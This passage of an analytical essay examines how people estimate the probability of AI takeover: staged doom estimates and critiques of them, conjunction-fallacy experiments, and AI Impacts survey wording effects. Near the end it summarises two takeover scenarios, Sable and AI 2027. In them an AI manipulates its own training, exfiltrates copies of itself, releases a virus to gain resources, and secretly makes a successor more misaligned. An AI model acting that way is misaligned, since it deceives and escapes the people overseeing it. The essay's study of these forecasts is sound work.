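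Grossi's second main argument concerns the stories nobody has thought of. If an ignorant person adds a single "other" story and gives it a 50% probability, her probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then learns that "other" consists of four separate stories and gives each of those 50%, it falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give "other" a probability or even a range, so nobody can give one to doom without assuming something about "other".

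That conclusion is too strong. His own examples run from 0.39% to 10.4%, and all of them are supposed to represent the same ignorance. This spread is a good reason not to give 50% to every box in a diagram, since the answer then depends on how many boxes the diagram has, but it doesn't show that every number for "other" is equally sensible. Someone who has looked hard for further ways to survive, and found only far-fetched ones such as rescue by aliens, has some reason to choose a figure well below 50%.

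### The exchange over the 2.6% estimate

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% with a list of the same sort. He says that humanity dies only if none of the things that would block doom happens, then goes through five of them. His estimate is for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, which is closer to takeover than the outcome Cappelen and colleagues consider.

| What might block doom | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Product so far |
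|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He originally gave AI a 70% chance of being able to disempower everyone, which made the total 2.3%. He raised the 70% to 80% after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer. He doesn't find the total reassuring, and compares it to the risk of being driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before.

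Besides saying that he conditioned each stage on the others, the blogger defends himself by contrasting AI with Silver's forecast. He argues that Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages if he had passed the first three. But he sees no guarantee that everybody dies, even if someone has built misaligned agents and there have been no warning shots. This is a fair but limited point, and a critic still has to show how particular stages are linked.

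Harms examines the reasons behind the numbers. The third stage applies only if ordinary training has already failed, but the blogger's reasons for optimism at that stage include steering an AI system's drives with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, and training it in many different environments. Harms objects that these methods have already failed by then, so the blogger is counting them twice. He would rather merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which leaves the total unchanged but shows how much confidence the two 70% figures imply together.

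In his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms took the second stage to mean one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. One commenter noted that the blogger had defined the stage as roughly all the methods now in use, and Harms accepted that much of his criticism of the single technique might not apply. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse. If every current method has failed by the third stage, the blogger can't appeal to any of them there.

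Harms finds a similar mistake in the last stage. The blogger thinks AI might be unable to kill everyone partly because it would need to run many experiments and couldn't hide them. But by that stage, no near miss has led people to shut the systems down. Harms asks why a system that nobody is worried about would need to hide its experiments.

He disputes the 60% estimate for the fourth stage, in which a near miss saves humanity, by splitting the stage into five steps. An AI system has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time. The 80% figure comes from the blogger's own remark that five stages at 80% multiply to about one in three. Replacing 60% with a third would raise his total to 4.4%.

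A commenter replied that the argument for doom is mostly a conjunction, so the argument against it must be mostly a disjunction, with many separate ways for doom to fail. That is right about the list as a whole, but a single safeguard can still have several requirements. A more serious problem is that Harms's calculation is open to his own objection. The five steps are far from independent, because a near miss frightening enough for everyone to notice would also make people more willing to unite and to keep a ban in place. His split shows that the blogger may have overlooked some requirements, but not that a third is a better estimate than 60%.

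Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. One is misuse, to which the blogger had separately assigned about 8%. Another, which bears directly on takeover, is that a single rogue superintelligence might seize control by threatening everyone with a weapon that the others couldn't stop, even if the great majority of them were aligned. Ordinary training could then work almost every time and still not prevent disaster. Harms adds that people might lose power gradually, by being outcompeted or by giving up more and more to keep up.

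If the blogger conceded all three points about his later stages, he would lower the chance that the third safeguard works to 50%, the fourth to a third and the fifth to 10%. His total would then be about 8%, three times what he published but still far below Soares's 90%. No change to the last three stages could raise it above 27%, the product of the first two. The blogger and his critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree mainly about whether ordinary training will make superintelligent AI safe, which can't be settled by rules about multiplying probabilities. Harms calls this difference over training the hardest to resolve.

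### Which way hedged answers push

Someone who knows nothing about AI might answer 50% to each of four questions. Her answers imply a 6.25% chance of doom if the questions are about safeguards that must all fail for doom to occur, and a 93.75% chance if they are about conditions that must all hold for survival.

Milder hedging tends to have the same effect when the true probabilities are high. The table takes four correct conditional probabilities and moves each of them a fifth of the way towards 50%, as before.

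| Four questions about | True answer to each | True chance of doom | Chance of doom after hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a requirement for survival is met | 95% | 19% | 45% |
| Whether a requirement for survival is met | 20% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Whether a safeguard fails | 95% | 81% | 55% |
| Whether a safeguard fails | 20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Hedging greatly exaggerates the risk of doom if humanity has to clear several hurdles and is likely to clear each one. It greatly understates that risk if humanity has several safeguards and each is likely to fail. When the true answers are below 50%, the effects reverse and are tiny in percentage points, though the estimated risk in the last row still nearly triples.

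Hedging causes the largest errors when someone uses Soares's or Bentham's Bulldog's list but disagrees with its author. Soares thinks humanity will probably fail most of its tests, so hedging would make his estimate of doom slightly too low. A more optimistic reader who used his list and cautiously gave each requirement 85% instead of 95% would overestimate the danger. Hedging would have made Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of doom too high, but a pessimist who used the same list and was reluctant to say 95% would get an estimate that was too low.

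An estimator can check her estimate by listing both the safeguards that would have to fail for doom and the requirements for survival, then seeing whether her chances of doom and survival add up to 100%. If she gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of failing and each of four requirements a 50% chance of being met, she gets a 6.25% chance of doom and a 6.25% chance of survival, which leaves 87.5% for outcomes that are neither.

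## The conjunction fallacy and the effect of vivid detail

An estimator whose two lists leave that much probability unaccounted for might stop using stages and judge takeover as a whole. If she does so by picturing one particular way for AI systems to take power, she risks the conjunction fallacy, and her estimate could be too high. The evidence for this error comes mostly from questions about people, illnesses and politics. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of it reflects bad reasoning and how much confusing questions.

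### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to students as 31 years old, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet nearly nine in ten students ranked it higher.

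Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice that one statement included the other. When people didn't, the two psychologists tried increasingly blunt versions of the question. In every version in the table, the same people judged both statements, so anyone who ranked the longer one higher contradicted themselves.

| Task | Participants | Share who put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" |
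|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 students with no training in statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students with some training | 90% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Pick the more probable of the two | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Rate each, with the shorter one reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
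| Choose which to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. The doctoral students had taken advanced courses in probability but did about as badly as beginners when the two statements appeared among six others. A separate group of 58 students read an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument for the wrong answer, which was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller.

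### Forecasts with and without a cause

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in Canada and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events that might happen in 1983. For each question, some participants saw an outcome alone, and others saw the same outcome with something that might lead to it. They chose one of nine probabilities, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

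| Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and it and the US suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

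The students answered the question about floods, and the forecasters answered the one about Poland. The averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. An invasion of Poland was only one possible reason for a diplomatic break, so the forecasters who were asked only about the break should have given the higher probability. Their average was less than a third of the average among colleagues who were asked about the invasion and the break together. Many people at the conference used scenarios in their work, so familiarity with the method did not prevent the error.

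Showing each version to different people avoids a possible misunderstanding. Someone who sees both might take the shorter one to mean a diplomatic break without an invasion, which could easily be less likely than a break with one. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters had no reason to read it that way, since each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman add that this design is closer to everyday life, where people rarely see a bare forecast and a detailed one side by side. Yudkowsky advises anyone with a favourite futurist to count the details in the futurist's predictions.

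The drawback is that no single forecaster gave inconsistent answers, so nobody knows how many would have changed theirs after seeing both versions. The Linda results suggest that many would not have. Beginners ranked "feminist bank teller" 3.3 on average and "bank teller" 4.4, with 1 as the most probable. These averages were the same whether one group judged both statements or two groups judged one each.

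### How detail makes an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda results by resemblance. The description brings a type of person to mind. People compare that type with the typical bank teller and the typical feminist bank teller, and judge the closer match more probable. Adding feminism improves the match, even though it rules out some bank tellers. To test this explanation, they asked 88 students to rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. The average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98. When they dropped the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

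Knowing the subject well didn't help people avoid the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories. One described a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank the two symptoms together as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Across five such cases, doctors who saw both options made the error 91% of the time. Expertise in AI is therefore unlikely to protect much against it.

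A detail can also make examples easier to think of. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median answers were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n". People recall words by their endings more easily than by their sixth letters, and they judge how common words are by how easily they come to mind.

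In the forecasts, the invasion of Poland raises people's estimates by supplying a cause. Resemblance and memory don't explain the effect very well, since an invasion of Poland is not typical of anything in the question. When asked for P(cause and outcome), people consider how strongly the cause would lead to the outcome, so their estimates lean towards P(outcome|cause), which is often much higher.

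Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of a causal link by removing it. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Age makes heart attacks more common, and 58% wrongly chose the second answer. In another version, the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man. The probability of each part stayed the same, but only 29% made the error.

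Motives can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman convicted of smuggling and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding also said he had done so to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive makes an act seem more likely mainly when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and is not obvious beforehand. A takeover story that explains why an AI system would want power could easily meet all three conditions for a reader new to the subject.

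People may also average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them, as they did in the experiments on combining noisy numbers. If someone gives Linda a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist, any average of the two is above 10%, but the chance that she is both can't be. Tversky and Kahneman accept that averaging may cause some errors, particularly when people receive the probabilities as numbers, but it can't cause all of them. They told 96 students about a runner whose best mile time that season was 4:06, and 48% thought he was more likely to run a very fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging can't explain those answers, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

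Random error of the kind Costello and Watts describe could also lead people to rank the longer statement above the shorter one. But if people judged both statements with equal amounts of error, this would happen less than half the time, far short of 85%.

*Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2008) develops a more charitable explanation, in which people judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement rather than how probable the statement is. As an invented example, suppose 2% of all women are bank tellers and a fifth of those are feminists, so 0.4% are feminist bank tellers. Among women who fit Linda's description, suppose 1% are bank tellers and four fifths of those are feminists, so 0.8% are feminist bank tellers. The description then halves the chance that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the chance that she is a feminist bank teller.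 It therefore supports the second statement better, even though that statement is still less probable. News about AI could mislead a forecaster in the same way, by fitting one detailed takeover story particularly well when that story is still less likely than takeover in general.

### What people take the question to mean

Critics have long suspected that people answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that judging the longer statement more likely is a fallacy only if people read the shorter one as leaving the extra detail open. Someone who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist can reasonably think it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist.

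This misreading probably accounts for some of the errors, but not for most of them. When Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the "bank teller" statement, the error rate fell from 82% to 57%. Part of that fall may have another cause, because mentioning feminism made the statement seem more likely. When different people rated each statement from 1 to 9, "bank teller" scored 3.3 on average and "bank teller whether or not" scored 3.9, although the two mean the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 62 doctors how they had read the list of symptoms, and 60 said they had taken each symptom as one of several the patient might have. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, designed bets that discouraged the misreading and still found frequent errors.

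Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, instead attribute the error to the word "probability". Listeners expect a speaker to tell them relevant things, and Linda's life story would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. So people interpret "probability" in a way that makes the story relevant, such as how plausible or conceivable each statement is. In their first study, 15 of 18 students in Munich made the usual error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

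They next described 200 women who fitted Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. In one group, none of the 20 people gave a higher number for the second, and in another only three of 23 did. Another version said that Linda was one of the 200 women, picked at random, and asked for probabilities. Of 24 people, 16 made the error. In all of these studies, each person judged both statements.

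The word "probability" clearly matters, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation doesn't fit every result. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25% did so when the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group. "Percentage" is no vaguer than "how many", and Hertwig and Gigerenzer class it as a mathematical meaning. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individuals makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

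Asking people to bet avoids the word "probability". This reduced errors in Tversky and Kahneman's study, but in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues found errors just as often with bets as with questions about probability. The professional forecasters' errors are also hard to explain by a vague word, because they answered on a percentage scale.

### A joint test by opponents

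Asking for frequencies may reduce the fallacy only because people who see both statements notice that one group is part of the other. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups for the frequency of each, and the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was again higher than for "bank tellers". Hertwig replied that "and" can be ambiguous, since someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone who is either. When he asked about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" instead, the effect disappeared.

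Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which different people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fell into each group. Hertwig proposed the clumsy phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" because it can't easily refer to women who are only one or the other. He predicted that this wording would remove the effect, but Kahneman disagreed. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

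| Experiment | Other groups to estimate | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Kahneman suggested afterwards that people who have other groups to compare rely on resemblance, while those who see a single phrase read it carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the extra groups in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the estimate for "and are". An experimenter might therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the right comparisons.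 Hertwig also distrusts comparisons between the answers of different sets of participants, and cites, among other work, an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which people rated the size of the number 9 more highly than other people rated 221.

The replication favours Kahneman's original position. Both phrases roughly doubled the estimate for Linda, with no meaningful difference between them. The result also counts against his later suggestion that people read a single phrase carefully, because participants had no other groups to compare and still gave the higher figure. Tentori and Crupi (2012) also report two experiments that contradict the claim that the meaning of "and" explains the error.

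But the replication found a clear exception in James, a talented and rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, whom Mellers and colleagues had used alongside Linda. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like James were Republicans and that about 15 were both Republicans and artists, so their estimates did not show the fallacy. In the joint test, the results for James had varied between experiments. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that he is a weaker example of his type than Linda is of hers. Participants thought 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 men like James were artists. They also thought James was more likely to be a Republican than Linda was to be a bank teller. The effect seems to be strongest when someone adds a very plausible detail to a very implausible claim.

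### Conjunction errors in AI models

AI models can make the same error. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that makes fast decisions by choosing from a list of answers and giving each a probability, instead of writing text. Jev was asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It got the familiar version right in all 500 trials and an edited version wrong in all 500, with average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers.

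They then wrote 30 more questions and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong 54% of the time overall. It answered eleven questions correctly every time and nine wrongly every time, and on two others, changing the order of the options took it from no correct answers to all correct answers. Jev may have learned the well-known version from its training data, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

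Earlier research had found conjunction errors in GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. More capable models tend to do better on questions of this kind. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of giving several models ten questions from psychology experiments about beliefs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Because these questions were well known too, a forecaster who wants a model's help with a takeover scenario should test it on new ones.

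### Which of the two judgements is wrong

Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce the error, and they warn that the results don't measure how common it is. Some added details don't produce it. When they described a man called Bill as unimaginative and lifeless, people thought he was less likely to be bored by music and also play jazz as a hobby than to fit each description separately.

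When the effect does appear, it can be large. The forecasters' estimate for the invasion and the break together was 3.4 times the estimate for the break alone, and the real inconsistency was probably larger. If they thought an invasion would cause half of all such breaks, for example, the two together should have had half the probability of a break alone, or 0.07%. Their estimate was almost seven times that.

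However, a gap of this kind doesn't show which figure is wrong. Suppose one group gives takeover a 5% chance and another gives takeover by one particular route a 10% chance. If the true figures are 3% and 1%, both groups are too high, and the second is far too high. If they are 20% and 15%, both groups are too low, and the group that saw the detailed story is closer to the truth. People who judge a bare outcome may fail to think of the ways it could happen, as support theory would predict. For example, the forecasters who gave a diplomatic break a 0.14% chance may not have thought of an invasion of Poland.

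Someone commits the conjunction fallacy if she thinks takeover by a stolen AI system is more likely than takeover by any route, but not just by giving takeover a high probability. A vivid story could inflate her overall estimate if she exaggerates the story's probability and then raises her estimate of takeover to match. It could also improve the estimate by drawing her attention to a route she had overlooked.

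Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages offers some protection against the conjunction fallacy. According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier studies found that people usually give two events together a higher probability than they would get by multiplying the probabilities they give each event. A staged estimate for a particular story will therefore tend to be lower than a direct one, and more accurate if the figures for the stages are about right.

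Tversky and Kahneman also warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, above one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing, even when the two are equally likely. A step-by-step story about AI systems taking power could therefore make takeover seem too likely, and one about humanity keeping control could do the same for survival.

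## Detailed takeover stories and the probabilities people give

In the Linda and invasion-of-Poland experiments, the researchers supplied the extra detail. People can also raise their own estimates just by picturing an outcome, without learning anything new about it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

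In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. A bowl invitation is a single event that is easy to picture, which may be why imagining the season affected that prediction more than the prediction of the team's record.

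Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event. They thought the event then seemed more likely because people had worked out causes for it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it has become easier to imagine. If he is right, a takeover story could raise a reader's estimate even if it explains events poorly.

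A later book chapter, co-written by the psychologist Reynolds, lists six studies from 1977 to 1983, including Carroll's, in which people judged a hypothetical outcome more likely after imagining or explaining it. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them.

Examples that come easily to mind can have a similar effect. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with a DNA match. They seemed to give more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Nobody can recall an example of an AI takeover, so a story may be the only example a reader has. The experiments don't show whether the reader's estimate was too low before the story or too high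 after it.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

To cure overconfidence, some consultants have clients write full stories about several possible futures, including what would lead to each one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this with political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts worked through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the probabilities they gave to the rival futures added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%.

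If an expert with that total shrank all her figures in proportion, a future she had given 30% would fall to 19%. Tetlock thinks the experts lost sight of the alternatives as they imagined one series of increasingly specific events, such as Quebec leaving, the rest of Canada fragmenting and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Each story was vivid and plausible, which made it hard to keep the others in mind.

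The exercise reduced accuracy most among the experts who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock divided experts into "foxes", who think flexibly and hold their views tentatively, and "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scored zero. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which was below the −0.01 for random guessing. The foxes took the exercise's scenarios seriously and became less accurate, especially if they specialised in the subject. The hedgehogs' accuracy didn't change, because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories.

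The loss of accuracy depends partly on how history turned out. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that raised estimates of a break-up would have made forecasts less accurate. The total of 158% is stronger evidence because it would be inconsistent whatever had happened.

A forecaster who reads a takeover story might make the same mistake without noticing. If she considers only takeover and no takeover, and raises takeover from 10% to 16%, she will lower the alternative to 84%, so her total will still be 100% and nothing will look wrong. She could check by separately judging several mutually exclusive futures, such as takeover by AI, permanent rule by a human dictator with obedient AI, and a world where neither occurs. If the total is well above 100%, the stories have probably inflated at least some of her figures.

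### The survey question that names a cause

AI researchers may have made a conjunction error about AI. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Takeover is closer to the second event, since the first also covers disasters in which people misuse AI they control.

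AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a higher median for the narrower question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a much larger survey a year later. A third group in that survey answered a question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within the next 100 years.

| Survey | Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
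|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, and nobody saw more than one. The groups are smaller than the full surveys because each question went to only a fraction of respondents, not because people skipped it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, this let the survey cover more topics, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

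AI Impacts notes that the narrower event must be less probable. It suggests that the result could be noise, since different people answered each question, or that people could be judging probability by resemblance, as they do in the Linda problem. Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022. Judging by how widely the answers varied, a gap of at least 4.8 points between the means would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The 2023 gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but with so many more respondents, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

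The medians exaggerate the difference. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three wordings. The 51% must belong to the question about control, because its median was 10% and the others' were 5%. An increase of at most about ten percentage points in that share was enough to double the median, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

Even so, as with the Poland forecast, the inconsistency is probably larger than the gap between the averages. If the researchers thought loss of control accounted for half of the risk from AI advances, their mean answer to the narrower question in 2023 should have been about 8%, not 19.4%.

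The design was also the same, so no individual gave contradictory answers. People gave higher answers only when the added detail was a cause. Adding a 100-year deadline slightly lowered the mean. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's account, because a deadline makes the event narrower but doesn't help anyone picture how it would happen.

However, some respondents may have read the question about control as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control AI, which is a conditional probability and could easily be higher. Others may have thought about loss of control only because the question mentioned it, in which case the 5% median could be the worse estimate.

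Concrete examples can also make an achievement by AI seem further away. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be 69 years later.

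The researchers asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that doing this may have changed the researchers' forecasts, although the questions also differed in other ways. If it did, imagining obstacles made automation seem further off, much as a detailed account of how humanity keeps control might lower someone's estimate of the probability of takeover.

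### Estimates before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that came to hear Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

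The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. On average, people also became more confident in their answers.

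The survey can't separate the effect of a vivid story from the effect of good arguments. Newcomers had the most to learn, so they would probably have changed their views the most in either case. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Soares also helped write the study of his own event.

Before the talk, attendees who already knew a great deal about the arguments did not give higher estimates than newcomers. If every encounter with the case for doom permanently raised people's estimates, these attendees should have started higher. They may also have heard more objections, or the effect may fade. Among AI researchers, by contrast, Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but people who already worry about a danger are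 more likely to spend time thinking about it.

### The stories of Sable and AI 2027

The two best-known takeover stories differ in how quickly AI becomes dangerous. The computer scientist Boaz Barak outlines both in his Windows on Theory essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable develops a desire to escape and take over. It manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology, making Earth uninhabitable for humans.

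*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, is more gradual. Each AI model in a series starting with Agent-1 helps to build the next and make it safe. The models become more powerful but less trustworthy, until a badly misaligned Agent-4 secretly ensures that Agent-5 is even more misaligned. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes the scenario as reaching a decision point near the end of 2027, after which human extinction may or may not follow.

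Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim that events will follow their story closely. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sable to illustrate one possible route, and they are much more confident about the ending than about the route, just as someone can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing its moves. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called their scenario a best guess. In their forecasts, 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates were later.

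A best guess of this kind can still be very unlikely. Suppose a story passes through 20 points where events could go one of two ways, and it always takes the option with a 70% chance. It is the most likely of about a million possible paths, but the chance that everything happens as told is only 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. The chance of takeover could be much higher, because many of the other paths may also end in takeover.

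Yudkowsky himself warned about the effect of such detail in his 2007 essay "Burdensome Details", where he advises readers to treat every added detail as a burden on a claim and to ask how anyone could know it. In one of his examples, a forecaster predicts that China will refuse to follow an agreement on controlling nanotechnology and that an arms race will begin. Yudkowsky asks how the forecaster knows that it will be China.

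Some details of the Sable story matter far more to its conclusion than others. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier picks out the story's tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond. If such machines were impossible, a superintelligent AI might still find another way to win. Collier objects mainly to the rapid leap from less than human to far more than human intelligence. She argues that the conclusion depends on this leap, because people get only one chance to make superintelligent AI safe if today's systems can teach them almost nothing about it. If progress is more continuous, they can learn from their mistakes. Yet by her count, the book gives the leap two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

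Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a reader gives a sudden leap a 30% chance, and thinks that the chance of doom is 90% with a leap and 20% without one. Her overall estimate should be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If the story leads her to take the leap for granted, she will say 90%. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast leap. For that to be true, the probability given gradual progress must be nearly as high as the probability given a leap. If it were 85% instead of 20%, the total would be 86.5%, and it would hardly matter which kind of progress the story described. His dispute with Collier is therefore mostly about how dangerous gradual progress would be, and adding or removing details from the story can't settle it.

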